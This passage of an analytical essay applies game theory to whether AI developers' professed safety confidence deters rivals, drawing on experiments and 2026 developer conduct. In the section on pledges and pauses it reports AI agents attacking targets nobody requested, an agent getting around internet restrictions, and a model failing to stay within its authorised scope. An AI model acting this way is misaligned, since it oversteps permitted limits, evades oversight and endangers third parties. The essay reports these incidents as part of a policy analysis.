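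A promise to pause seems more hopeful, because in a Stag Hunt the developer would want to keep it if the rival believed it. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this is not enough to make the promise credible. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a developer that secretly intends to race gets −5 if its rival pauses and −12 if its rival races, so it would make the same promise to get the rival to pause. A developer's claim to be terrified of its own system has the same weakness, since an optimist planning to race alone would also gain if its rival believed the claim.

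Economists disagree about how credible cheap talk is. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the idea that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the idea that it is never credible. Two developers in a Stag Hunt who both want a mutual pause may well be right to trust each other's promises, but a rival seems to have less reason to trust a boast made only to get it to give way.

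### Paying for a claim, or proving it

A claim is more informative if it would be expensive for a developer that didn't believe it to make. Suppose developers can post a deposit that they lose if their system fails a later safety test, and that being seen as confident is worth 6 to a developer. If the deposit is 60, a developer that puts its chance of failing at 5% expects to lose 3, so it posts the deposit. One that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose 18, so it doesn't. Any deposit between 20 and 120 would lead only the more confident developer to post, which lets rivals tell the two apart.

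The deposit shows what a developer believes, but a truly safe developer and an optimist with the same 5% estimate would both post it. Its forfeiture also has to depend on a test or a minor incident, because after a disaster there might be nobody left to collect it.

A developer could also show confidence by visibly wasting money, for example on an extravagant launch. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 2000 that "burning money" in this way can expand what a speaker can convey. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, proves that this advantage over ordinary cheap talk gradually disappears as the amount available to burn approaches zero, so a token gesture adds very little.

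A rival can learn more from a claim when the developer can prove it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. Under verifiable disclosure, a rival can learn even from silence. Suppose a developer's risk is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, the developer can prove the figure, and it wants to look safe. A rival that hears nothing would guess 25%, so a developer at 10% or 20% would publish its figure. The rival would then guess 35% from silence, so a developer at 30% would publish too. Only a developer at 40% would stay silent, so the rival could infer its risk.

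This depends on the rival knowing that the developer has a figure it could prove. Developers may have no accepted way to prove how likely their systems are to cause a disaster, in which case a developer could be silent just because it has no proof to offer. Most safety claims probably lie between the extremes, because they are hard to verify but a false one might lead to a lawsuit or a leak.

### Information, bias or bluff

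Suppose a developer says its system has only a 5% risk and appears ready to race, while its rival thought the risk was 30%. The rival could treat the statement as information (the developer knows something the rival doesn't), as bias (the developer believes the figure but is wrong), or as a bluff (the developer doesn't believe the figure).

These interpretations can lead to opposite responses. Let W be 10, L be 2 and D be 40, and suppose that each developer's system has a fixed risk which haste doesn't change. The rival thinks its own risk is r and the developer's is q. If the developer races and the rival pauses, the rival gets

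−2(1 − q) − 40q = −2 − 38q

If the rival races too, half the time it loses and gets that same amount. The other half of the time it wins, which is worth 10 − 50r. So it races if 10 − 50r is greater than −2 − 38q, which means

r < (12 + 38q)/50

When q = 30%, the rival races if its own risk is below about 47%, but when q = 5%, it races only if its own risk is below about 28%. Losing to a safe developer is less bad than losing to a dangerous one, so a rival with a moderately dangerous system has more reason not to race when q is low.

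The table shows how a rival with a risk of 35% responds. The last column gives the developer's true payoff if its actual risk is 30%.

| How the rival interprets the claim | Rival's expected payoff from pausing | Rival's expected payoff from racing | What the rival does | Developer's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information: the risk is 5% and the developer will race | −3.9 | −5.7 | Pauses | −5 |
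| Bias: the risk is 30% and the developer will race | −13.4 | −10.45 | Races | −10.15 |
| Bluff: the risk is 30% and the developer will pause if the rival does | 0 | −7.5 | Pauses | 0 |

(In the last row the developer really is bluffing, so it pauses too.)

If the rival believes the false figure, the developer avoids a contested race but still builds a system with a 30% risk. This is better for the developer than a contested race but worse than a mutual pause. If the rival sees the bias, it races, because it would rather take its own 35% risk half the time than let a developer it considers dangerous race alone. Visible bias works as a commitment here too, but it led the rival to give way only in the main Chicken example, where haste made a contested race more dangerous.

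A rival may also be unsure which interpretation is right, and set its estimate of the developer's risk somewhere between 30% and the developer's own figure of 5%. It pauses if that estimate falls below about 14.5%, which requires giving the developer's figure about 62% of the weight. That seems like a lot to give a competitor with an obvious motive to sound safe.

Persuading the rival can also backfire if the two developers use similar methods. Suppose the rival's system has all the risk of the developer's plus another 20 percentage points. With q at 30%, the rival's risk is 50%, above its threshold of 47%, so it pauses. If it comes to believe that q is 5%, its risk falls to 25%, below the new threshold of 28%, and it races because the developer has convinced it that the technology is safe enough for both of them. A developer in this position would rather keep good test results to itself,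 so the rival could no longer treat its silence as a sign of danger.

Outsiders often can't tell which interpretation is right. Heller and Winter suggest that strategically motivated bias may explain both the Bush administration's confidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and the wide gap between Israeli and American assessments of Iran's nuclear intentions before the nuclear deal. But they admit that other explanations are possible, because researchers can rarely find out what the participants privately knew.

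A deposit or a willingness to take a demanding test would help a rival rule out a bluff, since a developer that expected to fail would avoid both. The rival would still need the test result to tell whether the developer's belief reflects information or bias, because a biased optimist also expects to pass and may be happy to take the test.

### How long a disagreement can last

To dismiss a developer's confidence as bias, a rival has to trust its own estimate over the developer's. Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 limits when two rational people can do this. If they start from the same prior, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge, their estimates must be equal. (An estimate is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.)

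Suppose a safety method has an even chance of working, and two developers each run a private test that is right 80% of the time. One developer gets a positive result and puts the chance at 80%, while its rival gets a negative result and puts it at 20%. Once they exchange these estimates, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, so both should say 50%. If the first developer still says 80%, its rival learns that at least one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold.

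An accurate observer and an optimist may have started from different priors, which is quite plausible for advanced AI because nobody has a record of past disasters to calibrate against. They can then go on disagreeing indefinitely, even if each knows exactly what the other thinks and why. The earlier examples of visible optimism rely on this kind of disagreement.

The developer may also be reasoning badly, and more evidence may not correct the error. Heller and Winter cite experiments in which two people with conflicting beliefs saw the same data and each became more convinced of their own belief. Publishing more test results could therefore make an optimistic developer more confident, even while giving everyone else better reason to reject its view.

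Mistrust can keep two reasonable developers in disagreement. If the rival suspects that the 80% is a bluff, the developer's real estimate isn't common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply. Each side may hold useful evidence that the other discounts as posturing. Two honest developers could therefore disagree more than their evidence justifies, because each had a reason to lie.

The theorem is also a problem for the rival, because a persistent disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. A rival that takes this seriously will move some way towards the optimist's estimate, particularly if the optimist is a respected laboratory with more experience of its own system. The optimist's sincere error could then have some of the persuasive effect of real information. The rival can safely keep its own estimate only if it has independent reason to think the optimist's judgement is distorted, such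 as a history of missed warnings or a large financial stake in the answer.

### The other audiences

A developer can't easily show its optimism to its rival alone. Regulators, staff, customers and insurers will notice it too, and they may react badly. In the Chicken example, optimism gained the developer 7.27 compared with the mixed equilibrium. If its safety researchers resign in protest and their departure raises the true risk by 5 percentage points, the gain falls by 2.5. Lost contracts and regulatory delays would eliminate the rest if they reduced the payoff by just another 4.8. Other audiences may react well. Investors, for example, often like confidence.

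The developer also wants its rival to think that nothing will stop it, and its regulator to think that it would stop at the first sign of danger. Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that addressing two audiences at once can make a statement believable that neither would have believed in private, although it can also have the opposite effect. A safety claim that might bring in inspectors is more convincing than the same claim made privately to a competitor.

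How much a rival learns from a developer's stated optimism depends on what the other audiences punish. If courts or customers penalise a developer for turning out to be wrong, the penalty works like the deposit above and deters bluffers more than sincere believers. If a regulator imposes the same restrictions on anyone who sounds too confident, sincere optimists and bluffers are equally affected, so the rival learns less from a developer's willingness to accept those restrictions.

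Insurance could make an outsider's estimate of a developer's risk public. Suppose a developer seeks cover for an accident that would cost 20, and the insurer puts the chance of it at 30%, so a fair premium is 6. A developer that puts the chance at 5% thinks the cover is worth only 1 and may refuse it. The refusal suggests that the developer believes its own figure, but a rival can infer from the quoted premium that an insurer with money at stake thinks the risk is much higher. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, though, so premiums would reflect smaller accidents, which may be a poor guide to the largest risks.

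An independent evaluation could give the rival better evidence than the developer's word, but it matters who designs the test. Wolitzky points out that a speaker can achieve more by committing in advance to a rule for what it will disclose than by cheap talk. Suppose the developer will race in any case, and its system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 30%. The rival is the one from the table, with a risk of 35%, and it pauses only if it puts the developer's risk below about 14.5%. With no test, it would estimate 17.5% and race. A strict test that passes only the safer system would make it pause half the time. But the developer could choose a test that passes every safe system and 60% of the dangerous ones. A pass would then imply an average risk of about 14.4%, just low enough to make the rival pause, so the rival would pause 80% of the time. The rival isn't fooled, since it knows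 exactly how lenient the test is, but 37.5% of the systems that pass are dangerous.

An independent evaluator could report the risk directly. If it reports 30%, the developer's own statement loses any value as information. If the developer accepts the finding, its belief becomes accurate and the rival no longer faces an optimist. If the developer rejects the finding and keeps spending heavily to prepare for a race, it is probably not bluffing, and the rival can be fairly sure that the developer is biased. In the Chicken example, that would give the optimist the reputation it needs. Evaluation therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a belief that no evidence can change, unless a regulator or the developer's own board can act on the result.

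## Evidence from experiments and from developers' conduct

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond when they see a rival's optimism about its own safety. The closest experiments study people who race under a known risk or who overrate their own skill. AI developers' public risk estimates, promises and pauses give some idea of whether any of them behave as a strategic optimist would.

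### Racing in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played competing companies. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level split them. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished.

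At the 90% maximum, Unsafe development is a terrible bargain if both players choose it. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. (At the 10% maximum they can expect about 61.) Participants still chose Unsafe often at 90%. The preregistered comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, found no difference, and a separate measure of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression estimates and the discussion agree on this one.)

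In the main analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a participant would play Unsafe. After a rival's Unsafe move, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. This result is exploratory, and it weakens in the preregistered regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds by only about a third for a player who has just played Safe, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

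The evidence on the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is that being ahead raised those odds.

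If the response to rivals is real, participants treated speed as a strategic complement, going faster when their rivals did, which counts against an optimist's hope that its rival will slow down. But participants had little reason to yield, because a rival's Unsafe move didn't make their own setback more likely. The game therefore left out the extra danger of a contested race, which made the rival give way in Chicken.

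In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for the human participants. The models differed in how they responded to a rival. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, the rival's last move best predicted the next choice. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

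Some of the models also received a description of their company's chief executive. In races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it played Unsafe in 6% of its decisions if the executive was described as cautious and in 63% if the executive was described as bold. Describing the executive as bold is a little like a board choosing a bold chief executive, but the result doesn't show how a rival would respond to learning of that choice. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn that a model can choose a move without understanding the game. Another model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

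In an older experiment, from 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and each entrant below them lost $10, so entrants as a group lost money if they exceeded the market's capacity by more than five. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or trivia in others. More people entered when skill mattered. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

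AI developers also choose to enter their race, and may likewise forget that their competitors entered expecting to win too. But the entrants in the experiment were overconfident about their relative skill rather than their safety. They also decided simultaneously, so nobody's confidence could deter a rival from entering.

Testing strategic optimism would require a different design. Experimenters could give each player a private, imperfect reading of the risk and, in half the pairs, also show it to the other player. If strategic optimism works, rivals should play Unsafe less often when they can see a player's low reading than when an equally low reading is hidden. The experimenters would also need a version of the game in which two Unsafe players endanger each other, because otherwise the rival has no reason to yield.

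### What developers say about the danger

A developer trying to frighten its rivals out of the race would want to seem sure that its own system was safe, but the heads of AI companies seldom sound sure. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), a supplement to a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, collects several of their statements. Amodei put the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The supplement contrasts these figures with bridge engineering, where designers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years.

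These numbers describe AI in general, but a rival's decision depends on what a developer believes about its own system. The safety reports that companies publish with their models are more relevant, though they mostly cover the current model, not the far more capable one that might win the race. Anthropic's rating of the risk rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer trying to build a reputation for confidence would have had no obvious reason to publish that change. It's hard to infer much more from it, because outsiders can't convert either label into a probability.

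Racing doesn't require optimism, either. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he had held back on AI until he realised it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but added that he would want to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. This resembles the reasoning that made racing the best reply to a racing rival in the Stag Hunt. Someone who reasons this way might race at almost any level of risk.

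Anthropic's leaders claim to be unusually careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company's founders expected the overall risk from AI to be lower with Anthropic than without it. Rivals have reason to discount what a developer says when it warns of the general danger but vouches for its own care, though a sincere developer would say the same. Anthropic's claim may also reflect a low opinion of other developers rather than optimism about its own systems.

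Amodei doesn't seem to expect his rivals to yield. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says the purpose of leading is to get other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He also thinks AI can be built safely and says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a poor threat, because a rival can infer from it that evidence of danger would make Anthropic give way.

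His earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), fits strategic optimism better. In it he warns against "doomerism" and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Quartz thought it read partly as a positioning statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took Amodei to be affirming a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless (*On The Adolescence of Technology*). But a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless isn't counting on its own confidence to stop them.

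### Pledges, pauses and delays

The next month, Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is the closest thing in the record to a public commitment to race. It doesn't depend on optimism, though, because a developer that thought its own system quite dangerous could adopt the same policy if it also thought that pausing would only let someone else win the race. Competitors can also infer from the new policy that they can keep Anthropic racing by staying close behind, so it gives them no reason to slow down.

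By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He said Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, but left the other steps to coordination between companies and governments.

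Competitors at least voiced support for this call for caution. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Musk also endorsed the call, but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make it harder for rivals to see how far ahead anyone was, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

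A delay is better evidence than agreement, because agreeing requires no sacrifice. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident prompted this, that the delay could lengthen, and that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

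Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it wouldn't use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the promise almost laughably small. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate.

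The delay, whatever its size, is the opposite of what a strategic optimist would do. It looks more like the commitment to caution in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where such a commitment helps a developer if its competitors slow down too. It is unclear whether any of them will. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but all of them came out before Anthropic announced the delay, so they can't have been a response to it.

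OpenAI has stopped work more abruptly. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In each case OpenAI was reacting to its own systems, so a rival would have learned that bad results can stop it, which weakens any reputation for racing no matter what.

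No developer is publicly known to have slowed down because a competitor seemed sure of its own safety. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that did so would have little reason to announce it and might well call the slowdown a safety decision. Still, in the clearest public response of one developer to another in 2026, Altman matched the other developer's promise of more scrutiny.

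### What became of the evaluators

How much rivals can learn from the evaluators depends on how the two companies kept their promises.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company also gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members and can't see user data,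 legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication but can ask METR to redact information in categories fixed beforehand.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of what Altman had promised. One partner, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

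A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. If other employees become afraid to talk, evaluators will learn less than their formal access suggests.

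Accepting such scrutiny is some evidence that neither company is bluffing about its own safety, though it is weaker where the company decides what the evaluators may see. Whether either company is right about its safety has to be judged from the evaluators' reports.

### Why the people racing might be optimistic

Even if nobody uses optimism as a strategy, the people who race may still be too optimistic. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one explanation that requires no bias, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. Whoever acts will tend to be the person who has overestimated that value the most.

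Suppose the true risk is 30%, and each of five developers will build if its own estimate is below 20%. Their estimates are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Any one developer then builds 16% of the time, and at least one of the five builds 58% of the time. Those that build estimate the risk at about 15% on average, half its true value. In a Stag Hunt, one such developer is enough to start a race, because the others will respond by racing too.

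The 58% figure applies if the developers' errors are independent. If all five read the same research and make the same mistake, the chance that anyone goes ahead falls to 16%, but whenever one does, they all do. Sharing estimates would help if the errors are independent, because the average of all five would fall below 20% only about 1% of the time. Developers that can't share estimates could instead use a lower threshold. If each went ahead only when its own estimate was below about 12%, the chance that anyone did would drop back to 16%.

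Selection also affects who founds companies. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people who took the danger of superintelligence seriously in 2015 didn't start AI companies, and that those who did had convinced themselves it would be fine. If so, the optimism would come from who chose to enter the race, much as in Camerer and Lovallo's groups of volunteers.

Another explanation is motivated reasoning. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief is therefore convenient, but it could still be true, and Amodei may have held it before Anthropic existed. Motivated reasoning in general is well supported by the court-case experiments, where just being assigned a side shifted people's predictions. Anthropic's leaders have much more at stake than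 those participants did.

Developers may also see evidence that outsiders don't, such as unreleased models and private test results, and this might justify a low estimate of risk. Recent events count somewhat against this. Amodei raised the alarm after incidents inside the industry, including some at his own company, and OpenAI withdrew a model because of its internal tests. The CNBC report also says that Amodei's September essay followed the departure of researchers who were worried about existential threats. Those who left are not a random sample of the staff, but they had seen much of the same evidence as those who stayed.

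Finally, the statements may be meant for an audience other than rivals, such as investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have been responding to Claude's capabilities rather than to Anthropic's caution. The essay announcing the delay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day.

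It is also unclear whether a developer's audience encourages it to overstate or understate the risk. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that around 2015, executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the pacing proposals suspect government intervention would mainly protect established firms. If either suspicion is right, a developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a leader who privately put the risk at 5% might say 20%. Customers and insurers, however, would reward understating it. Public risk estimates can't establish what developers believe, because it is so easy to state a number one doesn't hold.

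### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations can account for the same low estimate of risk. They differ in how that estimate should change when the developer gets new evidence, and in what other signs we would expect to see.

| Why the estimate is low | Effect of fresh, independent evidence | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Usually raises it | People who declined to build had higher estimates from similar evidence |
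| Motivated reasoning | Changes it little while the stakes stay the same | Estimates fall after people join a company or receive shares |
| Private information | Supports it | Insiders predict incidents better than outsiders do |
| A statement for investors or regulators | Changes the statement only if the audience sees the evidence | Internal estimates differ from public ones |
| Strategic optimism | Changes it little, because the developer avoids or dismisses the evidence | The developer takes care that rivals see its confidence, and expects them to yield |

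In the example with five developers, suppose one that went ahead discards its first estimate and makes a new one with the same typical error. The new estimate will be above 20%, the threshold for stopping, 84% of the time. If selection is the main explanation, the optimism of developers who race should usually disappear when they make a new estimate. A rival that understood this would push for more testing rather than give way.

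Forecasts of ordinary incidents could test whether insiders know better. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 projects a 5% chance of a serious security or control failure, and four of them have one. If the estimates were right and the projects independent, the chance of four or more failures would be less than 2%. A developer with a good record would deserve more trust, though being right about small failures doesn't prove that it is right about a catastrophe that has never happened.

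Internal documents would show more than public statements do. Embedded evaluators could compare the risk estimates that staff use for planning with those that executives give in interviews, if the terms of their access let them publish the comparison. Showing that optimism had worked as a strategy, though, would require a rival's own record of deciding to hold back because it believed that a competitor would race whatever happened and that racing alongside it was too dangerous.
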